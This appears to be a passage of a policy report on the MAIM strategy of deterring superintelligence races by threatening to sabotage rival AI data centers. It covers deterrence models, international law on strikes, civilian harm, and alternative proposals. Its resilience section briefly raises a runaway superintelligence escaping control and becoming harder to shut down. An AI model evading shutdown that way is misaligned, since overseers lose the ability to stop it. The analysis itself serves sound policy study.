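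The comparison with aircraft is only partly helpful, because a Russian pilot can stay safe by avoiding the border, and Russia loses little if he does. An AI developer moves toward the red line whenever it improves its models, so staying well away from it would mean giving up ordinary progress that its competitors keep making. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they rely on continuing talks to clarify the line. If the talks fail, the rival could learn from a first, mild attack that it has gone too far, provided it notices the attack.

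### Striking too early or too late

A clear red line is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes two possible mistakes. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until China had won the race.

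Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely, because chips and data centers are easy to watch but don't reveal everything about a country's progress. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers did on comparable models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior American officials said they were surprised, and counting buildings in satellite images would not have warned them. A government would also have to monitor many developers at once. The spying this requires could help it steal the technology, and that might itself alarm the rival.

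Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count planes and missiles, but AI is much harder to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, as a small change to the model shows. Suppose a state that holds back still faces a chance m that its rival will bomb it by mistake, at the same cost c. Holding back is no longer safe, and racing pays if

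p < (G + mc)/(G + c)

With G at 100 and c at 400, a 10 percent chance of a mistaken strike raises the threshold from 20 to 28 percent. Missed projects also weaken the threat, because they lower p. A state has the most reason to stop if the attacker reliably strikes states that race and spares those that don't.

Mistakes also put pressure on the attacker, which may lose its last chance to act if it waits for better information. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so wants to attack first. Mazarr quotes a warning from his earlier commentary with Rehman and Mueller about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. In that case, the threat would encourage states to move quickly and secretly, the opposite of what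 MAIM's supporters want.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and worry about surprises even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that its inspections and agreed escalation ladders could reduce the danger.

MAIM did not create the problem, but whether it would help depends mainly on the inspections, and Abecassis finds the argument for those circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks that to escape the circle, a state would have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI. That would be a form of blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist it.

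### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is deterrence by punishment. It discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, which doesn't have to stop the attack itself. MAIM mostly relies on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the fixed cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

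(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If π is 10 percent and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage from retaliation. When the enemy's weapons are well protected, π is close to zero and no prize is large enough.

This condition, without I, is the same as the one for racing under MAIM, with 1 − π in place of p and D in place of c. Nuclear deterrence is strong because retaliation is very likely and catastrophic. A state that races to superintelligence faces a strike that may not come or may not work, and the strike might leave it little worse off than halting would.

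Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work:

- a clear red line
- a visible attack
- an identifiable attacker
- the ability to retaliate after being hit
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that don't escape their owner's control
- an understanding of all this on both sides

They think MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, reliable attribution and mutual understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

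Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because they think prevention requires neither retaliation nor attribution. They also note that MAD has survived even though states have often strained its assumptions. But a defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that MAIM is less stable than MAD because of poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work.

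The reply answers some of the seven points, but if MAIM relies on prevention alone, c is close to zero, and the rival will race unless it thinks an attack is almost certain to succeed. If the attack could lead to something worse than the loss of the project, a much less certain threat may be enough to stop the rival, but then MAIM relies on punishment after all. The escalation ladder includes this possibility, since the step above a kinetic strike is broader hostilities.

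Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. In his account, the nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, and each could be confident that its weapons would survive an attack. MAIM requires both sides to stay vulnerable and ready to strike first.

### Would the United States back down after an attack?

If the threat fails and the attacker strikes, the victim has to decide again whether to back down. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the United States would back down after a Chinese attack on American AI. He expects that a determined China could hold back American AI to some extent even without nuclear weapons, and that the United States would very much want to avoid a major war.

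American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and Delaney thinks the government would still answer to them. The United States could also live with a settlement in which both countries remained great powers. It might not even have to admit that it had given in, since it could say it was slowing down over its own safety concerns.

China might also make the project less valuable without destroying it. Delaney suggests it could insert malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then be afraid to use them, and would lose much of the military advantage.

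On the other hand, hawks might prevail by portraying any settlement as weakness. The United States might also take Chinese warnings for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. It could then continue the work in hardened sites or spread it over many data centers. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centers and hides its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article also found the strategy plausible, though destabilizing.

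The attack might also come while private companies still run most American AI development. Abecassis thinks a government might let them continue for fear of ruining its only chance of winning. Delaney expects the government to become more involved if China attacks. A government that takes charge could order either a halt or a crash program.

Delaney's estimate for MAIM as a whole multiplies this 60 percent by his figures for China, a 70 percent chance that it would fear losing nearly all its power and a 60 percent chance that it would then attack effectively:

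0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

His definitions suggest that the 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks, the attacks work, and the United States then gives up trying to build superintelligence alone. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. But he counts an attack as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is already 42 percent after the first two steps. The 25 percent also leaves out the case MAIM's supporters hope for most, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack. The total chance that MAIM restrains a race could therefore be higher.

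The three numbers are personal judgments, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. It would be 15 percent if each number were 10 percentage points lower and 39 percent if each were 10 points higher.

The 25 percent estimate covers every kind of maiming attack, and Delaney considers the severe kinds much less likely. Most of the 25 percent is therefore presumably the chance of cyberattacks and covert sabotage, not missile strikes.

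## Would a strike be lawful, and whom would it harm?

To judge a military strike, lawyers ask separately whether the attacking state had any right to use force against the other country, and whether it chose a lawful target and took enough care to spare civilians. A country defending itself against an invasion can still commit war crimes. As the legal website Just Security explains, the rules on targets bind both sides, no matter who had the right to go to war.

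### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from "the threat or use of force" against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. A state may use force on another state's territory with the other state's consent, with the authorization of the Security Council, or in self-defense under Article 51 against an actual or imminent armed attack.

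No country would consent to the bombing of its data centers, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution. A strike on one of their AI projects would therefore be lawful only if it counted as self-defense.

The ban on threats also matters, because MAIM is supposed to work through threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. A government that announced it would bomb any data center running an intelligence recursion could therefore break the law even if it never attacked.

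Lawyers disagree about how early a state may defend itself, and Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) sets out the main positions. On the strictest reading of Article 51, the enemy's attack must already have begun. A looser standard comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

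The loosest of these tests is met when a state is about to lose its last chance to protect itself, however far off the attack may be. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, has defended this test for more than twenty years.

| Test | What must be true before a state strikes | Does an intelligence recursion qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 51 | An armed attack has begun | No |
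| *Caroline* | An attack is about to happen and nothing else can stop it | No, if superintelligence is still months away |
| Last window of opportunity | The rival can attack and has decided to, and this is the last chance to stop it | Only the last condition is likely to hold |

Even the third test may not be law. Opinio Juris reports that four governments (the American, British, Australian and Israeli) have claimed such a right, while the 120-member Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly rejected any widening of Article 51.

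After Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Schmitt relaxed his first condition. He argued that a rival might meet it without having the weapon yet, if it could get one soon and then put it out of reach underground. This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, in which a state might strike because its rival is about to finish a bunker. But the rival must still have decided to attack. Israel could point to Iranian generals who had threatened to destroy it. A government that builds superintelligence for economic growth or scientific prestige has not decided to attack, and its rivals would have to infer that it had. If that government loses control of its AI, no state will have decided to attack.

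Corn and Jensen concluded in 2024 that Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even to a use of force, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defense. A recursion would be more alarming than the ordinary AI competition they were writing about, but it would still be research.

### The precedent of Osirak

Twelve days after Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in June 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the raid in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. All 15 members voted for it, including the United States, according to the Council's record of the vote.

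The Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter and told Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". It noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactory. It also recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

Most of this would apply to a data center at least as strongly. No treaty forbids a country to build superintelligence, and the project's owner would describe it as peaceful technological development. The attacker might also owe compensation. Inspectors could vouch for Iraq's reactor, which helped Iraq's case, but none could vouch for the AI project. If states agreed on inspections, as MAIM's supporters hope, a project that passed them would have much the same legal protection as Osirak.

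Failing inspections would not automatically make an AI project a lawful target. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, the Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany write that Iran's breaches of its nuclear obligations do not change their view that preventive self-defense is unlawful.

The Council could condemn Israel because no permanent member vetoed the resolution. For the same reason, it could condemn Iran in March 2026 for its attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, which it found to be a breach of international law. Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026) reports that thirteen members voted in favor and China and Russia abstained. If China or the United States bombed the other's data centers, the attacker would veto any such resolution. The law would then matter mostly through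 the reactions of other governments, which would probably depend on alliances. After Israel attacked Iran in 2025, the United States, France and Germany affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the attack.

The 2026 resolution is the closer precedent for sites abroad. A missile fired at an American AI project in the UAE would be an attack on the UAE, whoever owned the chips. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a country at war might feel compelled to hit data centers in neutral states, which could widen the conflict.

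### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. They claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". In their view, the state bidding for total power is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and threatening to stop it can be a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

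The claim is wrong as a statement of current law. Self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and acquiring a powerful capability isn't one. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that states may arm themselves as they like unless they have accepted limits. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that governments will come to regard such a project as an attack on them, even if it isn't one legally.

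Rehman and colleagues accurately describe a strike as unilateral and coercive. It would be unilateral because it would lack Security Council authorization, and coercive because it would aim to make another government change its policy. Sabotage that falls short of force can also be unlawful if it is coercive, because international law forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that the United States could lawfully corrupt some of the data China uses to train AI if this merely slowed China down, but perhaps not if it was meant to dictate what China did. MAIM's warning attacks are meant to dictate what a rival does, so making the warning clearer would weaken the legal case for the attack.

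Some unlawful uses of force have escaped serious condemnation. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the Dutch law professor Terry Gill cites NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo and perhaps Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor. He thinks other states may excuse such an action if negotiation had almost no chance of succeeding and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. A single strike on one data center might meet this standard if talks and milder measures had failed. Strikes on dozens of sites would not, nor would a strike launched during talks, which is one of Gill's criticisms of the 2025 attack on Iran.

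A treaty could speed up the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Members of the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would agree that self-defense may require them to disable or destroy AI hardware, and would thereby consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. But Article XII of the version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also allow strikes on countries that never joined. A treaty can't take away the rights of non-members, so these strikes would still need Security Council authorization or a real case of self-defense.

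The points above concern an attack that starts a war. Cohen and Shany argue that a state already at war need not justify each new attack under Article 51, though they think the fighting as a whole must remain necessary and proportionate. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, the lawfulness of bombing a data center would depend mainly on the rules on targeting.

### When a data center is a lawful target

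In war, armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

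Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt apply the definition in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A data center that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify. A contract between its owner and the armed forces would not be enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. Past training of a military model there would not be enough either.

The Intercept (2026) discusses Amazon's data center in Indiana, where Anthropic partly trained Claude, a model that American forces reportedly used in the war on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that such a data center could become a target if developers were currently using it to refine the model for military operations.

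A superintelligence project is harder to fit into the definition because most of its danger lies in the future. An attacker may consider an object's future use, but as Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy's forces will use the object. A worst-case assumption isn't enough, and neither is the mere possibility of converting the object to military use. Under MAIM, governments would be acting on something very like a worst-case assumption.

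The attacker must also gain a military advantage. Schmitt says that pressuring the enemy to negotiate does not count as one, so a strike meant as a warning would be lawful only if it also weakened the enemy's forces. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and accepts attacks on objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil exports. An enemy could use the same argument to justify attacking American data centers, because so much of the US economy depends on them.

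Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure whether a site is military must treat it as civilian. It can't bomb the site to find out, which is close to the reason Iranian state television gave for the Amazon strikes. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any military was using those data centers, but they reached no final conclusion on whether the strikes were lawful. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, consider the strikes likely war crimes.

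### Buildings with both kinds of user

Many data centers serve both armed forces and civilians. On the usual view, any real military use makes the whole building a military objective. But a large AI campus has several buildings, and the attacker has to assess each one separately.

Attacking even a lawful target may be illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count the loss of civilian servers inside a targeted building as part of that harm, while the United States and Israel would not. Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate because no missile can hit only the military servers.

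Klonowska and Schmitt think that a strike can bring a definite advantage even if the enemy has copies of its data elsewhere, but that the advantage is then smaller and justifies less harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, an attack that delayed a rival's AI by only a few weeks could justify very little such harm.

The law also leaves out much of the harm that people would notice. It counts death, injury and physical damage, including indirect effects that the attacker could have foreseen, but not inconvenience. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts on its own. Most of the disruption Russians experienced after the strikes on Yandex, such as failed payments and missing taxis, might therefore not count. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes an attack in Tehran on 11 March 2026 that hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah. The attack disrupted soldiers'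 pay and reportedly knocked out online banking, and these effects might not count either.

### Who would get hurt

A finished data center needs few workers for its size, and the fire at Yandex's Sasovo site hurt nobody. Strikes on other commercial buildings can kill more people, as in July 2026, when Ukrainian drones killed eight employees at two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries. Large data centers under construction can have thousands of workers on site, so a strike meant to stop a project before completion could kill far more people than one on a finished building.

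Engineers might become targets themselves, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, warn that an enemy could claim that employees who refine AI models for identifying military targets are taking such a part. The boundary is contested, but someone who trains a general-purpose model would be much further from the fighting.

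Attacking the power plant that supplies a data center may endanger people nearby more than attacking the data center itself. If the plant also feeds the public grid, losing it can interrupt hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment. Nuclear power stations have special legal protection because of the radiation they could release. This protection matters more as technology companies buy nuclear power for AI.

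People who depend on a data center's cloud services can live anywhere. Moffet and Travers point out that hospitals may keep patient records in a targeted data center, and that water and transport systems may run on software hosted there. Aid agencies could lose their communications when people most need help. An attacker is supposed to weigh such effects before striking, but it seldom knows which services a data center hosts.

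### Building far from cities

The proposal's advice to put large data centers in remote places would reduce deaths from blast, fire and missiles that miss. The Intercept compares this to the placement of American missile silos during the Cold War, which was meant to draw Soviet warheads toward thinly populated farmland. Remote placement would not protect people living near a data center, just as it did not protect those living near the silos.

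Remote sites suit AI training because nobody is waiting for an instant answer. Cloud customers usually choose a nearby region to reduce delays, so moving everyday services far away would slow them down. Distance doesn't protect those customers from a strike if the remote site also runs their services.

A government would also find it easier to order a strike that was expected to kill fewer people. For supporters of MAIM this is partly an advantage, since it makes the threat more credible, but it could tempt a government to attack on weaker evidence.

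### Separating dangerous projects from everyday services

MAIM can spare consumer AI services only if developers keep them separate from projects that might be attacked. The law may already require a similar separation. States must take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attacks, and Moffet and Travers think this obliges them to house military and civilian computing separately, though UNIDIR treats that as an open question.

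Some governments keep military data physically separate from civilian data. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon. But Hickey and colleagues, who advise companies on risk, say that providers often keep both kinds of data on the same machines, separated only by software, and that many providers may not be able to separate them physically.

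The legal distinction between military and civilian use also differs from the one MAIM needs, between a bid for superintelligence and ordinary AI. The law would protect a private company running an intelligence recursion with no military involvement, but not a routine Pentagon logistics system.

Outsiders would struggle to tell what a data center is being used for. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a data center's services may not be apparent "from the outside or even inside". An intelligence recursion would be especially hard to spot because it would consist largely of running many copies of a model, which is also how a developer serves its customers. Satellites can't show whether the copies are serving customers or designing their successors.

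Inspectors with access to the machines might be able to tell a developer's most dangerous work from the work it does for customers. But a developer that feared an attack would have reasons both to help them and not to. Separating the dangerous work would protect its customers, but it would also show a rival which building to hit and remove much of the civilian harm that might have deterred it.

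## What do supporters and opponents of strike planning recommend?

Most published advice on preparing to bomb a rival's AI data centers comes from think tanks and nonprofits. One recent report recommends that the United States study the option in case China pulls ahead in AI. Other writers would use force only to uphold an international ban. Critics of MAIM mostly want to make such attacks pointless or unnecessary.

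### The CNAS report

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He asks how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China, assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists. He doesn't predict whether it will arrive.

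One of his nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work out "when and how the United States might intervene" if China seemed about to build AGI. The wording assumes that intervention might be right, but the exercise could also lead officials to rule it out. American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and then decided to let China test its bomb.

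The report's summary and recommendations don't mention bombing or data centers. Stokes discusses bombing elsewhere, as one of several diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options. He considers a scenario in which a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, overturns an American lead of some months. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

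Stokes also warns against bombing, the option he describes. In a passage quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez, he says it would be the most dangerous choice and the most likely to lead to war. He adds that it would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

His wider analysis gives further reasons for caution. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers do not focus on it the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. He also accepts that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, which would leave no obvious moment to intervene.

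Stokes proposes that, instead of bombing, the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal China's AGI. Theft would leave the Chinese data centers intact and let the United States catch up. But he admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organized to gather technological secrets.

### From "consider" to "bomb"

Many news outlets turned this into a call for war. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes that demand to Stokes. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026, German for "crazy proposal") also describes the United States bombing China's data centers, but the article's first sentence describes advice to examine far-reaching measures. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes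 the report as a proposal for strikes.

Several of these accounts rely on a more carefully worded story in the South China Morning Post. It said Stokes urged the government to consider strikes, including preventive ones before China had AGI, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

The headlines are wrong, but the report is more than a neutral study. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify strikes, which is an early stage of strike planning. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centers over how they might or might not be used in the future. Stokes had not recommended strikes, but Hartung's objection would apply to any plan that came out of the assessment.

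Stokes's approach also differs from MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to know that a bid for dominance would bring sabotage, so that neither makes one. Stokes wants the United States to keep developing AI and prepare to intervene if China gets ahead. Beijing could see this as a plan to win the race by force.

### How Chinese media responded

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) covered the report on 4 September under a headline that called the idea extremely reckless. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that openly discussing military strikes poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition does not justify declaring war. A day later, Kankan News (2026) featured Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute who, according to the headline, attributed such talk to American anxiety. WinFuture reports that Chinese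 state media equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism.

At the event, Stokes compared thinking through AGI to the way an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons and worked out what they meant for policy. Kankan News, a Chinese outlet, made the comparison more pointed by applying it to the preventive strikes themselves.

MAIM depends on the rival understanding a threat of sabotage as a limited response to a particular danger. The Chinese commentators saw hostility and panic, and none of them discussed which kinds of AI development China might avoid to be safe. Their commentary appeared on news sites written for the public, so it may be weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to a private warning from the American government. But it suggests that public debate about strikes is a poor way to communicate a red line.

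### Strikes to enforce a treaty

In a 2023 op-ed in TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky also proposed airstrikes on data centers, but to enforce an international moratorium on training the most advanced AI. The moratorium would have no exceptions for governments or their militaries. If a country outside the agreement violated it, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

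MIRI researchers later drafted treaties along these lines. Their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

A strike under such a treaty would have a better claim to legitimacy than a unilateral one. The attacker would be enforcing a limit that it also obeyed, whereas a state that bombs its rival and keeps building superintelligence gains an advantage from the attack. Members would also have agreed to enforcement in advance, though non-members would not have.

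Another proposal is to draw a clearer red line. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line: a rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and it must be possible to communicate it clearly. He thinks the intelligence recursion fails these tests, so he prefers a line around chipmaking or concentrated computing power.

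The drawback is that the treaty would forbid far more. Abecassis says the aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether. The limit would also weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Members would have to keep lowering it, and they could disagree over each reduction.

A treaty would perhaps differ most from MAIM in verification. Treaty members would accept inspectors before any crisis, whereas MAIM relies on threats to obtain inspections. A refused inspection or a missing shipment of chips would also be easier to show to other governments than a secret estimate of how close a rival was to superintelligence.

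None of this would make it safer to bomb a nuclear power. If China or the United States signed the treaty and then cheated, the other members would face the same risk of escalation as under MAIM. The threat would be most credible against smaller countries without nuclear weapons. That might be enough if the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, both kept the agreement. But the treaty would then depend much more on their cooperation than on airstrikes.

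The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. CNAS reports that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, Stokes said the best outcome he could foresee from the next round was that both sides would call it constructive.

### Making attacks fail

Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends that the United States give up the threat of preventive attack and make its own AI industry hard to attack, an approach he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". He favors it because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country total control. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to produce quick results, and new discoveries still have to be tested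 and manufactured.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States could make this official doctrine and work with China on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI, and keep investing so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.

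The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience. For data centers, this means dispersing, concealing, and hardening them, defending them against physical and virtual attack, and building spare capacity. For the rest of society, it means stronger cybersecurity, better protection of infrastructure, and practice at working when systems fail. The United States would also keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. His model is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

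MAIM's supporters would object that hardening data centers frightens rivals into attacking before the work is finished. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes is meant to reduce that fear, but hiding data centers works against this aim. If both countries do it, each will know less about the other's AI, and good intelligence is supposed to be one of the strategy's main sources of reassurance.

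His prediction of gradual progress matters even more. He concedes that leaders might act dangerously if they believed a sudden advantage was coming, even if they were wrong. If an intelligence recursion compressed years of research into months, the country that was behind might have little time to adapt, and it would see promising not to attack as accepting defeat.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also borrow an idea from Cold War nuclear strategy, in which riding out an attack means surviving it instead of having to fire first. They worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would neither look worthwhile nor stop technological progress, and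 developing ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI produces.

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it. Their strategy therefore depends less on a forecast than Mazarr's does, but it still assumes that defenses can keep up. They might not if an AI invented and fielded new weapons faster than anyone could respond, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

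Resilience also does little about loss of control. MAIM and the treaty are both meant to stop a dangerous project before it produces a system that nobody can control. A country that has protected its own data centers is still exposed to a superintelligence that escapes from someone else's. If every country makes its data centers harder to disable, a runaway system may also be harder to shut down.

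### Promising not to crush rivals

Patell and Guest's recommendation is for the country that expects to lead in AI, which they assume is the United States. A rival might attack because it fears that the United States would use superintelligence to destroy it as an independent state, which they call "trampling". They propose "restraint", meaning that the United States would show in advance that it would not do this even if it easily could.

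The United States could do this even though private companies build most American AI. Patell and Guest point out that the military might buy its most important capabilities from these companies, and that rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

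The simplest measure is a public promise. Political scientists call this "tying hands", because the embarrassment of breaking the promise makes it harder for the government to change course later. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its word, and superintelligence could make that gain enormous. A trillion-dollar penalty, for example, would equal about 3 percent of the American economy today, but about 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

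Embarrassment may be an especially weak penalty here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish broken promises by withholding future cooperation, which would matter little to a country that no longer needed it.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. Their ideas for restraint include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to block certain AI capabilities. They describe some other mechanisms as highly speculative because the required technology doesn't exist yet.

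If China expected to catch up eventually, it might need the promise only until then. Patell and Guest also reject the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries, arguing that its purpose is to spare the United States a very damaging war. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest reply that states could build trust deliberately. They concede that their trust-building measures would probably not be enough if China were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A less certain rival would be easier to reassure but also less likely to attack.

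### What each proposal would do about data centers

| Proposal | A government's own data centers | Its rival's data centers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Leave them vulnerable | Threaten to disable a project that bids for dominance | The rival races anyway, or a strike leads to war |
| Stokes's exercise | Keep using them to develop AI | Study when and how to intervene | The rival takes the planning for a decision to attack |
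| Treaty with enforcement | Limit them and admit inspectors | Apply the same limits, by force if necessary | A nuclear power cheats or refuses to join |
| Mazarr | Disperse, conceal, harden and defend them | Promise not to attack, but watch closely | A sudden breakthrough, or suspicion about hidden sites |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Make them resilient | Leave them alone and counter the weapons they help create | The rival's weapons improve faster than the defenses |
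| Patell and Guest | Limit what the AI can be used for | Leave them alone | The rival doesn't believe the promise |

Resilience would discourage an attack by making it less effective, and restraint would do so by reducing the danger that motivates it. Leaders who consider subjugation as bad as nuclear war, and put its chance at 50 percent, would accept up to 25 percentage points of additional nuclear risk for an attack that removed half the danger. If the rival dispersed its data centers so that an attack removed only a tenth of the danger, the leaders would accept up to 5 points. If the rival's promises instead lowered the chance of subjugation to 20 percent, they would accept up to 10. With both measures, they would accept up to 2. A government can therefore make an attack much less attractive without perfect defenses or complete trust.

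Other recommendations are hard to combine. If the United States rehearsed strikes on Chinese data centers, China would be unlikely to believe a promise never to launch them. Stokes recommends both the exercise and more diplomacy with China, but the reaction to his report shows that the exercise can easily interfere with diplomacy.

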